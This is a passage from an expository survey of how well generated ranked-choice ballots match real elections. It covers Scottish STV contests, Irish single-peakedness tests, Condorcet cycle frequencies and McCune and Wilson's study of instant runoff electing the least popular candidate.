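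The test shows that short ballots help predict the rankings of voters who ranked everyone. It cannot show what voters who stopped after Bruce and Webber thought of the other five candidates, or whether they had any opinion.

This uncertainty may affect election results less than expected. McCune and Naber extended partial ballots in all 1,070 contests by copying from voters whose ballots began the same way, until they had no more ballots to copy from. This changed 130 of the 3,718 seats, or 3.5%. But when they added the strongest losing candidate to every ballot that had room and did not already include that candidate, the winners changed in 745 contests. The 3.5% figure therefore assumes that voters with short ballots would have continued like the others.

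### Preserving winners

The third test used the 125 seven-candidate contests that filled four seats. Duchin and Tapp trained each generator on all the ballots from a contest, generated ten new elections and compared their STV winners with the original winners. Even resampling the real ballots changed winners about 6% of the time, because some contests were very close. Maximum entropy did nearly as well as resampling. The faster succession model and the positional generator were less accurate, but both did substantially better than picking the four candidates with the most first choices. The head-to-head generator did poorly. Results for 157 contests with three winners were very similar.

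First choices explain much of this result. The succession model and the positional generator both start each ballot according to the real shares of first choices, whereas the head-to-head generator reproduces these shares badly. First choices also decide most Scottish contests. Bardal and colleagues found that STV elected exactly the candidates with the most first choices in 74% of the 1,070 elections. A generator can therefore often preserve the winners even if its lower rankings are unrealistic. The better generators still improve on first choices alone, which shows that they also retain some useful information from the lower rankings.

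Duchin and Tapp used positionwise distance, which depends only on the frequency matrix, to measure how closely the generated elections matched the originals. Surprisingly, maximum entropy matched them more closely than the positional generator, which is built from that matrix. One likely reason is that the positional generator has to skip candidates it has already ranked, which distorts the frequencies it started from.

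The faster methods should not be trained on their own output. Each round of training and generating makes stopping more likely, and repeated rounds remove contradictions between voters until every ballot fits a single order of the candidates, although different ballots may include different candidates. In three Scottish contests that Duchin and Tapp examined, the ballots came very close to this state after a few dozen rounds.

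### Another Pentland Hills or a new election

All these tests compare generated ballots with real ones from the same ward. A model trained on Pentland Hills can produce a thousand versions of that contest, which can show whether small changes in the votes would have changed the winners. But every version has the same seven candidates and similar party blocs, so the thousand versions are still evidence from only one ward if the question is about Scottish wards in general. The 15 Aspen samples on the earlier map have the same limitation because they all came from a single contest.

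Duchin and Tapp acknowledge that their model cannot generate an election with different candidates, and Awadelkarim and Ugander say the same of theirs. An experimenter could train a separate model on each of the 1,070 contests, but none would generate a contest with 20 candidates, because the largest Scottish contest had 14. Generating a new election also requires assumptions about how candidates and voters differ from one election to another.

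The parameter ranges that Faliszewski and colleagues recommend for the Mallows, urn and Euclidean models allow any number of candidates. But the ranges are based on a few overall properties of an election, and the resulting elections may not have anything like Scottish parties or ballot lengths.

Some models first generate an order of parties and then fill in the candidates. *District Size Matters* (2026) explains one of these, the slate Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter who supports party A picks an A candidate for each place with a fixed probability, as long as both parties have candidates left. If this probability is 0.95 and each party has three candidates, the order A, A, B, A, B, B has a probability of 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 4.3%. The order B, A, A, A, B, B has the same probability, although a loyal supporter of party A seems much less likely to put a B candidate first than third.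 The slate Bradley–Terry model compares every A candidate with every B candidate, which makes the second order less likely than the first.

The Cambridge sampler instead takes ballot patterns from real votes in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which has used STV for its city council since 1941. As *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives* (2026) describes, the sampler chooses the party of a voter's first choice and then draws a pattern from Cambridge voters who started the same way. Many of these patterns are short, so the generated ballots vary in length.

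*Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) applies the sampler to Los Angeles, with six candidates divided into progressives and moderates. Most of the generated ballots ranked fewer than six candidates, and many ranked candidates from only one group. The ballot lengths come from Cambridge, so they are realistic for Los Angeles only if its voters would behave the same way.

Patterns from Scotland may not apply everywhere. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) warns that ballots from multi-seat contests differ fundamentally from single-seat ballots. In Pentland Hills, the two most common party sequences exist only because the Conservatives and the SNP each nominated two candidates.

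Duchin and Tapp suggest combining succession counts from many elections, for instance by party. Such a model could use how often Green candidates follow SNP candidates across Scotland to generate ballots for a ward with new candidates. Testing it would require leaving whole wards out of the training data, not just some ballots from each ward.

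## Whether real rankings follow a left-to-right order or another simple structure

Scottish voters tend to rank candidates of the same party together. Many theorists assume a stronger pattern, in which all voters place the candidates in the same left-to-right order and prefer those closer to their favourite. Researchers can test this assumption and two related ones directly on the ballots.

### Single-peaked, single-crossing and group-separable elections

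An election is single-peaked if one ordering of the candidates, called an axis, fits every ballot. A ballot fits the axis if the voter's top two candidates, top three and so on always form an unbroken stretch of it. On the axis A, B, C, D, a voter whose favourite is D must rank D, C, B, A, while a voter whose favourite is C may put either B or D second. Calver, Pallan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* that no voter may skip a candidate on the axis, so the ballot B, D, C, A, which skips C, does not fit. Choosing another axis would not help if two other voters cast A, B, C, D and D, C, B, A, because those ballots fit only this axis and its mirror image.

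An election is single-crossing if the voters can stand in a line along which each pair of candidates changes order at most once. For example:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, A, C
- Voter 3: B, C, A
- Voter 4: C, B, A

Along this line, B overtakes A, then C overtakes A, then C overtakes B, and none of these changes is undone. If a fifth voter with the ballot A, C, B is added, every arrangement of the five voters undoes at least one change.

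An election is group-separable if every set of two or more candidates splits into two groups such that each voter ranks one whole group above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better. Suppose A and B belong to one party, C and D belong to another, and the ballots are A, B, C, D; B, A, C, D; D, C, A, B; and C, D, B, A. Every voter ranks both members of one party above both members of the other. Adding the ballot A, C, B, D would break the pattern because it ranks C between A and B.

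All three structures rule out most rankings. With ten candidates, a single-peaked axis and a group-separable pattern each allow 512 of the 3,628,800 possible complete ballots. A single-crossing election can contain at most 46 different ballots, because each of the 45 pairs of candidates can change order only once.

### Why theorists and generating models use them

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) traces interest in such structures to two classic problems. Majority preferences can form a cycle, and voters can gain from misreporting their preferences under every reasonable voting rule with three or more candidates. Both problems disappear when preferences are single-peaked.

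In an example from Calver and colleagues, the candidates lie on the axis A, B, C, D, and 50 voters have A as their favourite, 51 have B, 90 have C and 20 have D. If these 211 voters line up by favourite, the middle one supports C, and C beats every other candidate head-to-head. A rule that elects the middle voter's favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie. A supporter of A could change the result only by claiming a favourite to the right of C, and any such change would move the winner further from A.

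Computer scientists are also interested in single-peaked elections because some voting rules have winners that are very hard to compute in general but easy to compute for these elections. Many of the fast algorithms need the axis as input, but a program can quickly find one if it exists.

Several statistical cultures always produce elections with this kind of structure. Walsh's and Conitzer's models generate single-peaked ballots, and one-dimensional Euclidean elections are always both single-peaked and single-crossing. Szufa and colleagues found that Walsh's elections differ considerably from Conitzer's, even though both are single-peaked, and that Conitzer's resemble the one-dimensional Euclidean ones.

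### Exact tests on real data

Real elections almost never fit any of these structures exactly. Boehmer and Schaar cite two earlier tests. Mattei found that 0.03% of three- and four-candidate elections derived from Netflix ratings were single-peaked. Regenwetter and colleagues found no evidence of such structures in five-candidate presidential elections of the American Psychological Association (APA).

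*Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) tested 25 PrefLib files with complete ballots, and none was single-peaked. The files included the T-shirt survey and a class of 15 students who ranked six factors affecting their performance, so even a small electorate can fail to be single-peaked.

Boehmer and Schaar found slightly more structure in their 6,000 elections derived from sports results, music charts and indicators. Of these, 1.3% were single-peaked, 2.3% single-crossing and 1.6% group-separable. Almost all of the structured elections came from the boxing data, where 77 of the 500 elections were single-peaked, 138 single-crossing and 101 group-separable.

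The boxing results are weak evidence about left-to-right orders, because boxing rankings barely differ from one another and a unanimous election automatically has all three structures. Boehmer and Schaar call the elections that have these structures rather degenerate. In all, 181 elections had at least one of the structures, and 37 had all three. Single-crossing elections may be the most common because the votes are weekly rankings. If every fighter who overtakes another stays ahead, putting the votes in date order is enough to show that the election is single-crossing.

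An exact test is also harder to pass in a larger electorate, because a single odd ballot can break the pattern. With three candidates, for example, an election is single-peaked only if at least one candidate is never ranked last. If each voter has a one in a thousand chance of casting a ballot that does not fit, an electorate of 30 would pass 97% of the time, but an electorate of 15,000, about the size of an APA election, would pass about once in three million elections. A failed exact test on a large electorate therefore cannot distinguish a society with no common axis from one in which nearly everyone shares an axis.

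### Removing voters or candidates

A more forgiving test counts how many voters or candidates researchers must delete before the rest of the election fits. The two counts can differ greatly. If 50 voters rank A > B > C > D and another 50 rank D > B > C > A, no axis fits both ballots, so making the election single-peaked requires deleting half the voters. Deleting candidate A alone also works, because the remaining rankings, B > C > D and D > B > C, both fit the axis C, B, D. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) uses a similar example to show that deleting candidates can be far more useful than deleting voters.

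Boehmer and Schaar computed how few candidates, or how few votes, must be removed to make each of their elections single-peaked, single-crossing or group-separable. Each election has 15 candidates and 30 votes. For all three structures, about 15% of elections needed at most four candidates removed and 56% needed at most ten. When they removed votes instead, half of the elections needed at most 23 deletions to become single-peaked or group-separable, and at most 20 to become single-crossing.

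Most of these distances are close to the maximum of 13, which is enough for any election because any two of the 15 candidates fit any axis. An election that needs ten removals has only five candidates left when it fits. Even the monthly Spotify charts, whose rankings change slowly, needed up to five removals in half of the elections. The daily charts from different countries always needed at least nine.

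### Two Irish constituencies

The most detailed test on political ballots uses data from the 2002 Irish general election. *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations* (Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, 2013) examined Dublin West, which had nine candidates, and Dublin North, which had twelve. Its main tests used only complete ballots, 3,800 from Dublin West and 3,662 from Dublin North.

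A program searched for the axis that fits the most voters. It built each axis from the outside in, because a voter's last choice must be at one end, and abandoned a partial axis once too few voters could still fit. The best axis fitted 109 voters in Dublin West (2.9%) and 14 in Dublin North (0.4%), so making the elections single-peaked would mean deleting more than 97% of these voters in Dublin West and more than 99% in Dublin North.

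Allowing several axes hardly helps. Even if each voter has to fit only one of them, Dublin West needs at least 35 axes and Dublin North at least 262. A simple procedure that repeatedly picks the best remaining axis used 447 and 1,452, respectively.

These fits are poor but better than chance. If 3,800 people ranked nine candidates at random, the best axis would fit about a dozen of their ballots. For Dublin North, random rankings would produce three or four that fit. The Irish ballots therefore contain some pattern that an axis can capture, though the pattern need not be political. Agreement about which candidates are good also makes ballots more alike, and similar ballots are more likely to fit the same axis.

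Complete ballots are also an unusual sample, since only about one voter in eight in Dublin West and one in twelve in Dublin North ranked every candidate. Some of these voters may have filled the last places carelessly, which would break a pattern that holds among the candidates they cared about.

### What a second dimension changes

Voters may judge candidates on two issues, such as economic policy and national identity, so Sui and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional version in which each issue has its own axis. A voter must prefer candidate X to candidate Y if X stands between the voter's favourite and Y on both axes, but may rank X and Y either way if X stands between them on only one.

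The best pair of axes Sui and colleagues found fitted 65.7% of voters in Dublin West and 47.3% in Dublin North. When the program could ignore two candidates per ballot in Dublin West and three in Dublin North, possibly different ones for different voters, the fit rose above 99%. They conclude that preferences in these elections are nearly single-peaked in two dimensions, but acknowledge that a weaker assumption also predicts less.

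How much less depends on how well random ballots would fit. For example, nine candidates could be placed on the axes A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I and F, G, H, I, A, B, C, D, E. No candidate is between a member of A–E and a member of F–I on both axes. A ballot with C first therefore only has to respect the order within A–E and can put the other four candidates anywhere. If the program ignores A and E on this ballot, only B and D remain from C's group, and they are on opposite sides of C, so any ranking with C first fits.

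The table compares the Irish results with the share of random ballots that such a pair of axes would fit, using the best group sizes in each case. A wider search might find pairs that fit more random ballots.

| Candidates ignored per ballot | Dublin West | Random, 9 candidates | Dublin North | Random, 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | at least 25% | 47.3% | at least 17% |
| 1 | 93.5% | at least 77% | 80.5% | at least 36% |
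| 2 | 99.7% | at least 99% | 93.8% | at least 84% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | at least 99.7% |

The fits above 99% are not evidence of structure, because random ballots would fit about as well. The results with at most one candidate ignored are better evidence for a second dimension, because real ballots fit noticeably more often than the random ones in the table.

Adding a third axis would make the test useless for these elections. Elkind and colleagues prove that *d* axes can fit every possible election with up to 2^(2^(*d*−1)) candidates. The limit is four candidates for two axes and 16 for three, so any election the size of either Irish contest would pass a three-axis test. Two-dimensional structure is also much less appealing in theory than a single axis, because it doesn't rule out majority cycles.

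### Counting swaps

Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, measured the distance from a structure by counting the swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to make every ballot fit, without deleting any ballots or candidates. A voter who reverses two similar candidates then adds one swap to the total, instead of being counted as not fitting at all.

The synthetic elections, 1,000 from each of several models, have 8 candidates and 96 voters each. The table gives the average number of swaps per voter. Two ballots of this length can differ by at most 28 swaps.

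| Generated elections | To group-separable | To single-peaked |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 4.82 | 7.00 |
| Mallows, norm-φ = 0.7 | 4.66 | 5.35 |
| Mallows, norm-φ = 0.3 | 2.49 | 1.87 |
| Mallows, norm-φ = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Urn, α = 0.2 | 2.85 | 4.06 |
| Euclidean, two dimensions | 2.59 | 2.81 |

Faliszewski and colleagues describe many of these elections as close to group-separable. But even impartial culture ballots, which have no structure, need fewer than five swaps each to become group-separable, so a real election at that distance would not support group-separability.

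In the Mallows rows, elections approach single-peakedness as voters agree more, even though the model has no left-to-right axis. Random ballots are therefore not a sufficient benchmark either. To support a common axis, a real election should be closer to single-peaked than Mallows elections with the same level of agreement. The evidence would be stronger if the best axis matched something known independently, such as the parties' positions, or if an axis found from half of the ballots also fitted the other half.

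Faliszewski and colleagues also examined PrefLib's 3,685 complete elections with 3 to 15 candidates, and their program finished 3,102 of them within an hour each. Sports elections were mostly closest to a group-separable structure, often a special type called caterpillar, in which every voter ranks one particular candidate either first or last, another either first or last among the rest, and so on. Music charts were more often closest to single-peaked elections, and elections from experiments were split about evenly.

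Most of the elections came from the small Google DeepMind discussion groups, so the overall totals mostly reflect those groups. The comparison also shows only which structure is nearest to each election, and an election can be far from all of them.

### Short ballots and party blocs

Truncated ballots make any axis appear to fit the data better. If unranked candidates count as worse than ranked ones, a short ballot fits an axis as long as each candidate after the first is next to one already ranked. On an axis with seven candidates, the share of possible ballots that fit falls quickly as ballots get longer.

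| Candidates named | Ballots that fit | Possible ballots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| 2 | 12 | 42 | 29% |
| 3 | 20 | 210 | 10% |
| 4 | 32 | 840 | 4% |
| 7 | 64 | 5,040 | 1% |

When Sui and colleagues included truncated ballots in a preliminary test, the best single axis fitted about 6% of voters in Dublin West and 6.5% in Dublin North, which had looked much less structured than Dublin West on complete ballots. Short ballots have fewer opportunities to contradict an axis, so the increase is not evidence that the people who cast them see politics along a line.

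This matters even more in Scotland, where many ballots name only one candidate and so fit every axis. Party loyalty adds to the problem. The most common Pentland Hills ballot names only the two Conservatives, so it fits any axis that puts them side by side, wherever the other parties stand. A useful test would focus on voters who rank several parties and check whether those voters move between parties in a common order.

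Group-separability requires every voter to keep the groups apart, and those party blocs don't guarantee this. In the 2012 Midlothian contest, some voters ranked one Labour candidate first and another party's candidate second. If they ranked the other Labour candidate lower down, they split the Labour bloc.

American ballots raise a similar difficulty. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* narrows larger contests to their last three candidates, and its simulations assume that 35% of voters name only one, to match typical American elections. With three candidates, an axis fits every complete ballot that does not rank its middle candidate last. At least one candidate is ranked last on no more than a third of the complete ballots, so an axis with that candidate in the middle fits at least two-thirds of them. Ballots that name one candidate fit any axis, so with 35% of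 voters casting them, some axis would fit at least 78% of all voters, however the rest ranked the three.

The same paper proves that if preferences over three candidates are complete and single-peaked, instant-runoff voting (the single-winner form of STV) cannot elect the candidate with the most last places. A real election with that outcome would therefore rule out a common axis. Finding no such elections would be much weaker evidence for one, since the outcome occurs in only about 7% of large impartial-culture elections.

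## Whether real and generated elections behave alike under voting rules

Many experiments with generated elections record only who wins. A statistical culture with unrealistic ballots might still be good enough for these experiments if voting rules behave on its elections as they do on real ones. Researchers have tested this mainly by counting how often one candidate beats all the others and by comparing the winners under different rules.

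### Condorcet winners and majority cycles

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate one-to-one. When majority preferences form a cycle at the top, no such candidate exists, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives the standard example, in which three voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate.

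Under impartial culture with three candidates, each candidate is equally likely to win any head-to-head contest, but a candidate's results against the other two are correlated. Candidate A comes first on about a third of the ballots and gains a vote against both B and C. A comes last on another third and loses both votes. On the remaining third, A gains one and loses the other. A's margins in the two contests therefore have a correlation of 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In a large electorate, A beats both rivals with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 30.4%, compared with 25% if the contests were independent. Each of the three candidates has this chance, so a Condorcet winner exists in 91.2% of elections and is absent in 8.8%.

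For *m* candidates, the probability of a Condorcet winner is

*m* ∫ φ(*y*) Φ(*y*/√2)^(*m*−1) d*y*.

Here *y* is how well a candidate does overall, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(*y*/√2) is the chance that such a candidate beats any given rival. The formula is a simpler form of the limit in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025). With ten candidates, it gives a 51.1% chance of a Condorcet winner. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that this chance falls with each added candidate and tends to zero.

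*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that a Condorcet winner can be much rarer under other distributions than under impartial culture, which some researchers had suggested was the worst case. For example, a large electorate split evenly among the three rankings above would always produce a cycle.

### How rare cycles are in real data

Popov, Popova and Regenwetter looked for cycles in APA elections. Boehmer and Schaar report that 6.7% of the elections in one dataset had no Condorcet winner, compared with under 0.3% in every other dataset.

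The largest test used film ratings. In *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith derived 14 million three-film elections and 11.4 million four-film elections, each with at least 350 voters. Only 0.05% of the four-film elections had a cycle through all four films. A user counted as a voter only if they gave every film in the election a different rating, and Mattei and colleagues warn that this selection may make Condorcet winners more common. They also point out that most people agree on which films are good.

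Barbaro and Kurella's own data come from surveys after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella turned the ratings into rankings. They found one cycle, in the 2011 Peruvian presidential election. The cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

Their data also suggest why cycles are rare even when contests are close. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle, as long as D66 still beat GroenLinks. The only ranking without ties that helps reverse both puts GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents gave that ranking, because few people rank a centrist party below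 parties on both sides of it. Cycles can be rare for this reason even if preferences don't fit a left-to-right order exactly.

Desai and Kalandrakis studied 196 parliamentary elections and found no strict Condorcet winner in the vast majority of them. This appears to conflict with the other findings, but every election had at least one unbeaten party, so the missing winners result from ties, not cycles.

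Cycles do occur in public elections. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab. The table compares the real data with impartial culture.

| Elections | Candidates | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture, large electorate | 3 | 8.8% |
| | 4 | 17.5% |
| | 5 | 25.1% |
| | 10 | 48.9% |
| | 15 | 60.9% |
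| Scottish, Australian and US contests, last three candidates | 3 | under 1% |
| Netflix films | 4 | under 0.4% |
| National election surveys | 3–9 | 0.4% |
| Boehmer and Schaar, all datasets | 15 | 14% |
| Boehmer and Schaar, city rankings | 15 | 63% |

Impartial culture produces cycles in voters' majority preferences far more often than real elections do, while several other models produce few or none. In a large Mallows electorate, for every pair of candidates, a majority agrees with the central ranking, so the top candidate in that ranking is always the Condorcet winner. One-dimensional Euclidean elections also always have a Condorcet winner, apart from ties, because their ballots are single-peaked.

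### Why the sizes have to match

The last two rows of the table look much worse than the others partly because their elections have 15 candidates but only 30 votes each, and an even number of votes allows ties. Boehmer and Schaar found that 8% of all their elections, and 28% of those from the city rankings, had an unbeaten candidate who had tied at least one contest. That leaves about 6% of all elections, and 35% of the city elections, in which every candidate lost to someone.

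Ties affect generated elections in the same way. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* shows that under impartial culture with three candidates, the share of elections with a strict winner is close to its limit for odd numbers of voters but clearly lower for even ones. With 15 candidates and 30 voters, a normal approximation puts the share at roughly 20%, about half that in a large electorate. The city rankings produce a strict winner more often, in 37% of elections, partly because the 30 votes are drawn from only 12 rankings, which makes exact ties less likely.

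Very small electorates follow a different pattern. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner* (2025) cites a result by May that, with three voters and a growing number of candidates, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of candidates. Quadrupling the number of candidates therefore halves the probability.

In one generated set, 55% of the elections had a Condorcet winner, compared with 99% of real three-candidate contests. This gap doesn't establish that the generated elections are unrealistic, because they had far more candidates. Each had 100 candidates and 100 voters, a size that Szufa and colleagues describe as common in research on electing committees. At that size, impartial culture would produce a Condorcet winner only about 5% of the time, so 55% reflects a good deal of agreement among the voters. Real political elections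 of this size are too scarce to establish what a realistic figure would be.

### How often voting rules agree

Plurality counts only first choices, the Borda count gives *m* − 1 points for first place, down to zero for last, and instant-runoff voting is the single-winner form of STV. None of the three always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and the table shows how often they do.

| Data | Plurality | Borda | Instant runoff |
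|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix films | about 95% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Boehmer and Schaar, all datasets | 88% | 88% | 94% |
| Boehmer and Schaar, city rankings | 46% | 77% or more | 60% |

Earlier studies mostly reported that voting rules agree in practice. One of the best known, *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, compared the Condorcet method, Borda and plurality in four APA elections with five candidates and large electorates. Barbaro and Kurella found similar agreement in their national surveys, where 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners.

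Boehmer and Schaar trace much of this agreement to the Condorcet winner, whom most rules tend to elect. Across all their elections, plurality and Borda chose the same winner 74% of the time, and instant runoff agreed with a simpler two-round runoff 96% of the time. In elections without a Condorcet winner, agreement between the two runoff rules fell to 82%, and agreement between every other pair of rules fell by 27 to 48 percentage points. A generated set with too many cycles will therefore make the choice of voting rule seem more important than it usually is.

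The number of voters per candidate also matters. With 30 votes and 15 candidates, each candidate gets an average of two first-place votes, so one or two ballots can decide a plurality election. In an APA election, candidates average thousands of first-place votes.

Borda did worst in the two Formula 1 datasets, where it chose the Condorcet winner 77% of the time. One likely reason is that a fast driver who comes last on a single lap, for instance because of a pit stop, gets 14 fewer Borda points than for winning it, but loses only one vote in each head-to-head contest.

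Rules can also agree on the winner but rank the other candidates very differently. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, examine a 2022 contest in Renfrewshire, Scotland, with five candidates. Cathy McEwan of the Scottish National Party was the Condorcet winner and came first under all five rules they tried. Kate Hughes, one of two Labour candidates, came second when each voter's top three choices earned one point each, but last under plurality and STV. For at least one pair of candidates, only about 31% of voters agreed with the order under plurality and STV, counting each voter who ranked neither as half in agreement. The Borda order matched the majority preference for every pair.

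Sana and colleagues then scored the rules on 1,070 Scottish elections, first by how well a rule's full ranking matched majority preferences and second by how little the ranking changed when one candidate withdrew. Borda most often had the highest scores. It also did best on ballots generated from a model that gives each candidate a random strength but has no parties, so in this case an experimenter using only generated data would have picked the same rule. However, both scores concern complete rankings of the candidates, while Scottish voters were electing several councillors by STV.

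### Can instant runoff elect the least popular candidate?

A more demanding test is whether generated elections reproduce unusual results. In February 2026, David McCune and Jennifer Wilson made such a comparison in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* Instant runoff can never elect the candidate who loses every one-to-one contest, so they used four other definitions of the least popular of three candidates:

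- the Borda loser, who has the fewest Borda points;
- the Bucklin loser, who has the fewest first and second choices combined, or the fewest first choices if someone has a majority of them;
- the candidate with the most last places;
- the candidate with the lowest social utility, whose total distance from the voters is greatest. This applies only to models that give voters and candidates positions in space.

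In one example, six voters rank A, B, C, eight rank B, C, A, four rank C, A, B and one ranks C, B, A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 10 to 9. Yet A has the lowest Borda score, with 16 points to B's 23 and C's 18, and is also the Bucklin loser. This election has a majority cycle and so no Condorcet winner, but instant runoff can also eliminate a Condorcet winner when there is one. In a centre squeeze, a centrist who would beat each of two rivals head to head is eliminated first for having the fewest first choices.

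For the Euclidean models, McCune and Wilson generated 100,000 elections per setting, each with 4,001 voters. They placed voters and candidates on a line or a plane, with positions clustered around one peak or, to represent a polarized electorate, two. They also calculated exact or near-exact probabilities for impartial culture and for impartial anonymous culture, in which every possible tally of ballots is equally likely.

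The real data consist of 325 Australian, 1,128 Scottish and 401 American contests. Only 142 of these had exactly three official candidates, so McCune and Wilson ran instant runoff on the other contests until three candidates remained. If a ballot ranked only one of the three, they filled in the other two in the same proportions as other ballots with that first choice. The table shows how often the instant-runoff winner was the least popular candidate once these ballots were filled in.

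| Elections | Borda loser | Bucklin loser | Most last places | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial culture | 2.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | – |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 1.8% | 5.0% | 6.4% | – |
| Line, one peak | 1.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Line, two peaks | 8.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Plane, one peak | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Plane, two peaks on each axis | 12.1% | 2.2% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
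| Australia | 0.3% | 3.4% | 5.8% | – |
| Scotland | 1.5% | 5.5% | 9.0% | – |
| Scotland, one candidate per party | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% | – |
| United States | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% | – |

None of these models fits the real contests on every measure. The line models fail most clearly, because the candidate with the most last places never wins in them but sometimes wins in real contests. The one-peak plane model elects Borda losers about as often as real contests in Australia and the United States do, but it elects too few Bucklin losers. Impartial culture comes fairly close to Australia and Scotland in how often the candidate with the most last places wins, but this may well be a coincidence, because it produces roughly nine times too many elections without a Condorcet winner.

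The Scottish figures also depend on how parties nominate candidates. When McCune and Wilson kept only the strongest candidate from each party, the share of winners with the most last-place votes fell from 9.0% to 3.4%. A model of single-winner elections should therefore not aim to match the 9.0% figure.

### What short ballots change

McCune and Wilson repeated the simulations, giving each voter a 35% chance of naming only one candidate. In the plane model with two peaks on each axis, the winner had the lowest utility in 21.2% of elections, up from 2.7%. In the line model with two peaks, the share rose from 0.7% to 9.8%.

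A simple example suggests why. Suppose B has 2,000 supporters on the left, while A has 1,200 on the right and C has 800. C is eliminated first. If all ballots are complete, C's votes bring A level with B at 2,000, and a few voters near the centre decide the result, tending to choose whichever candidate is closer to the middle. But if 35% of C's supporters rank nobody else, A gains only 520 votes and loses by 2,000 to 1,720, even if B is much further than A from most voters.

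Truncation had the opposite effect on Borda losers, whose share of the wins fell from 12.1% to 0.3% and from 8.9% to 2.3% in the same two models. The Borda count used here gives each unranked candidate half a point, the average for second and third place. B therefore gains points from right-wing voters who name only one candidate, which helps B avoid last place.

When McCune and Wilson used the real ballots without filling in missing rankings, instant runoff elected no Borda losers in Australia or the United States and four in Scotland. The Scottish number rises to 10 if unranked candidates get no points and to 57 if they get a full point, as if each had come second. For Bucklin losers, the Australian share fell from 3.4% to zero and the American share from 2.2% to 0.5%.

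The simulations cut ballots short at random. McCune and Wilson mention cut-offs based on ideological distance as an alternative but did not test them.

### Matching winners and matching ballots

Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann had earlier looked for a model that reproduces real three-candidate elections. In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections* (2012), they tested the usual models against a large collection of real votes and found little support for them, according to Mattei and colleagues. They proposed new models that fitted better. *How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (2014) then simulated elections with a two-dimensional spatial model designed to match actual ones, and estimated how often ties and nine voting paradoxes occur under 14 rules. Black's and Nanson's rules, which always elect a Condorcet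 winner when there is one, had the fewest problems of most kinds, especially with few voters.

This approach tests a model's ballots and infers from them whether its outcomes are realistic, but a model can produce realistic outcomes even if its ballots are wrong. Mattei and colleagues compared several models with the shares of the six possible rankings in their three-film elections, and none fitted well. The best was one they call uniform culture, in which voters with the same first choice are equally likely to rank the other two films either way. Its average distance from the real shares was about 0.17, compared with 0.31 for impartial culture.

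In uniform culture, C's supporters split evenly between A and B, so A beats B exactly when A has more first choices. In a large electorate, the plurality winner is then always the Condorcet winner, and cycles cannot occur. The Netflix elections are similar, with almost no cycles and a plurality winner who is the Condorcet winner about 95% of the time. Uniform culture would therefore be a fair substitute for the real ballots in an experiment that only measures how often plurality elects the Condorcet winner. It would be useless for studying how second choices depend on first choices, because it assumes no such dependence.

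An accurate model can also fail to reproduce the real winner when a contest is close. Redrawing the real ballots changed the winners in some of the close Scottish contests used to test the succession model. In the Minneapolis race, Gordon dropped out with 2,800 first choices to Worlobah's 2,879, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. A model with the right probability for every ballot would reverse that final 19-vote margin about four times in ten by chance. Failing to reproduce Worlobah's victory would therefore be weak evidence against a model. A model that elected her every time would make the race look less close than it was.
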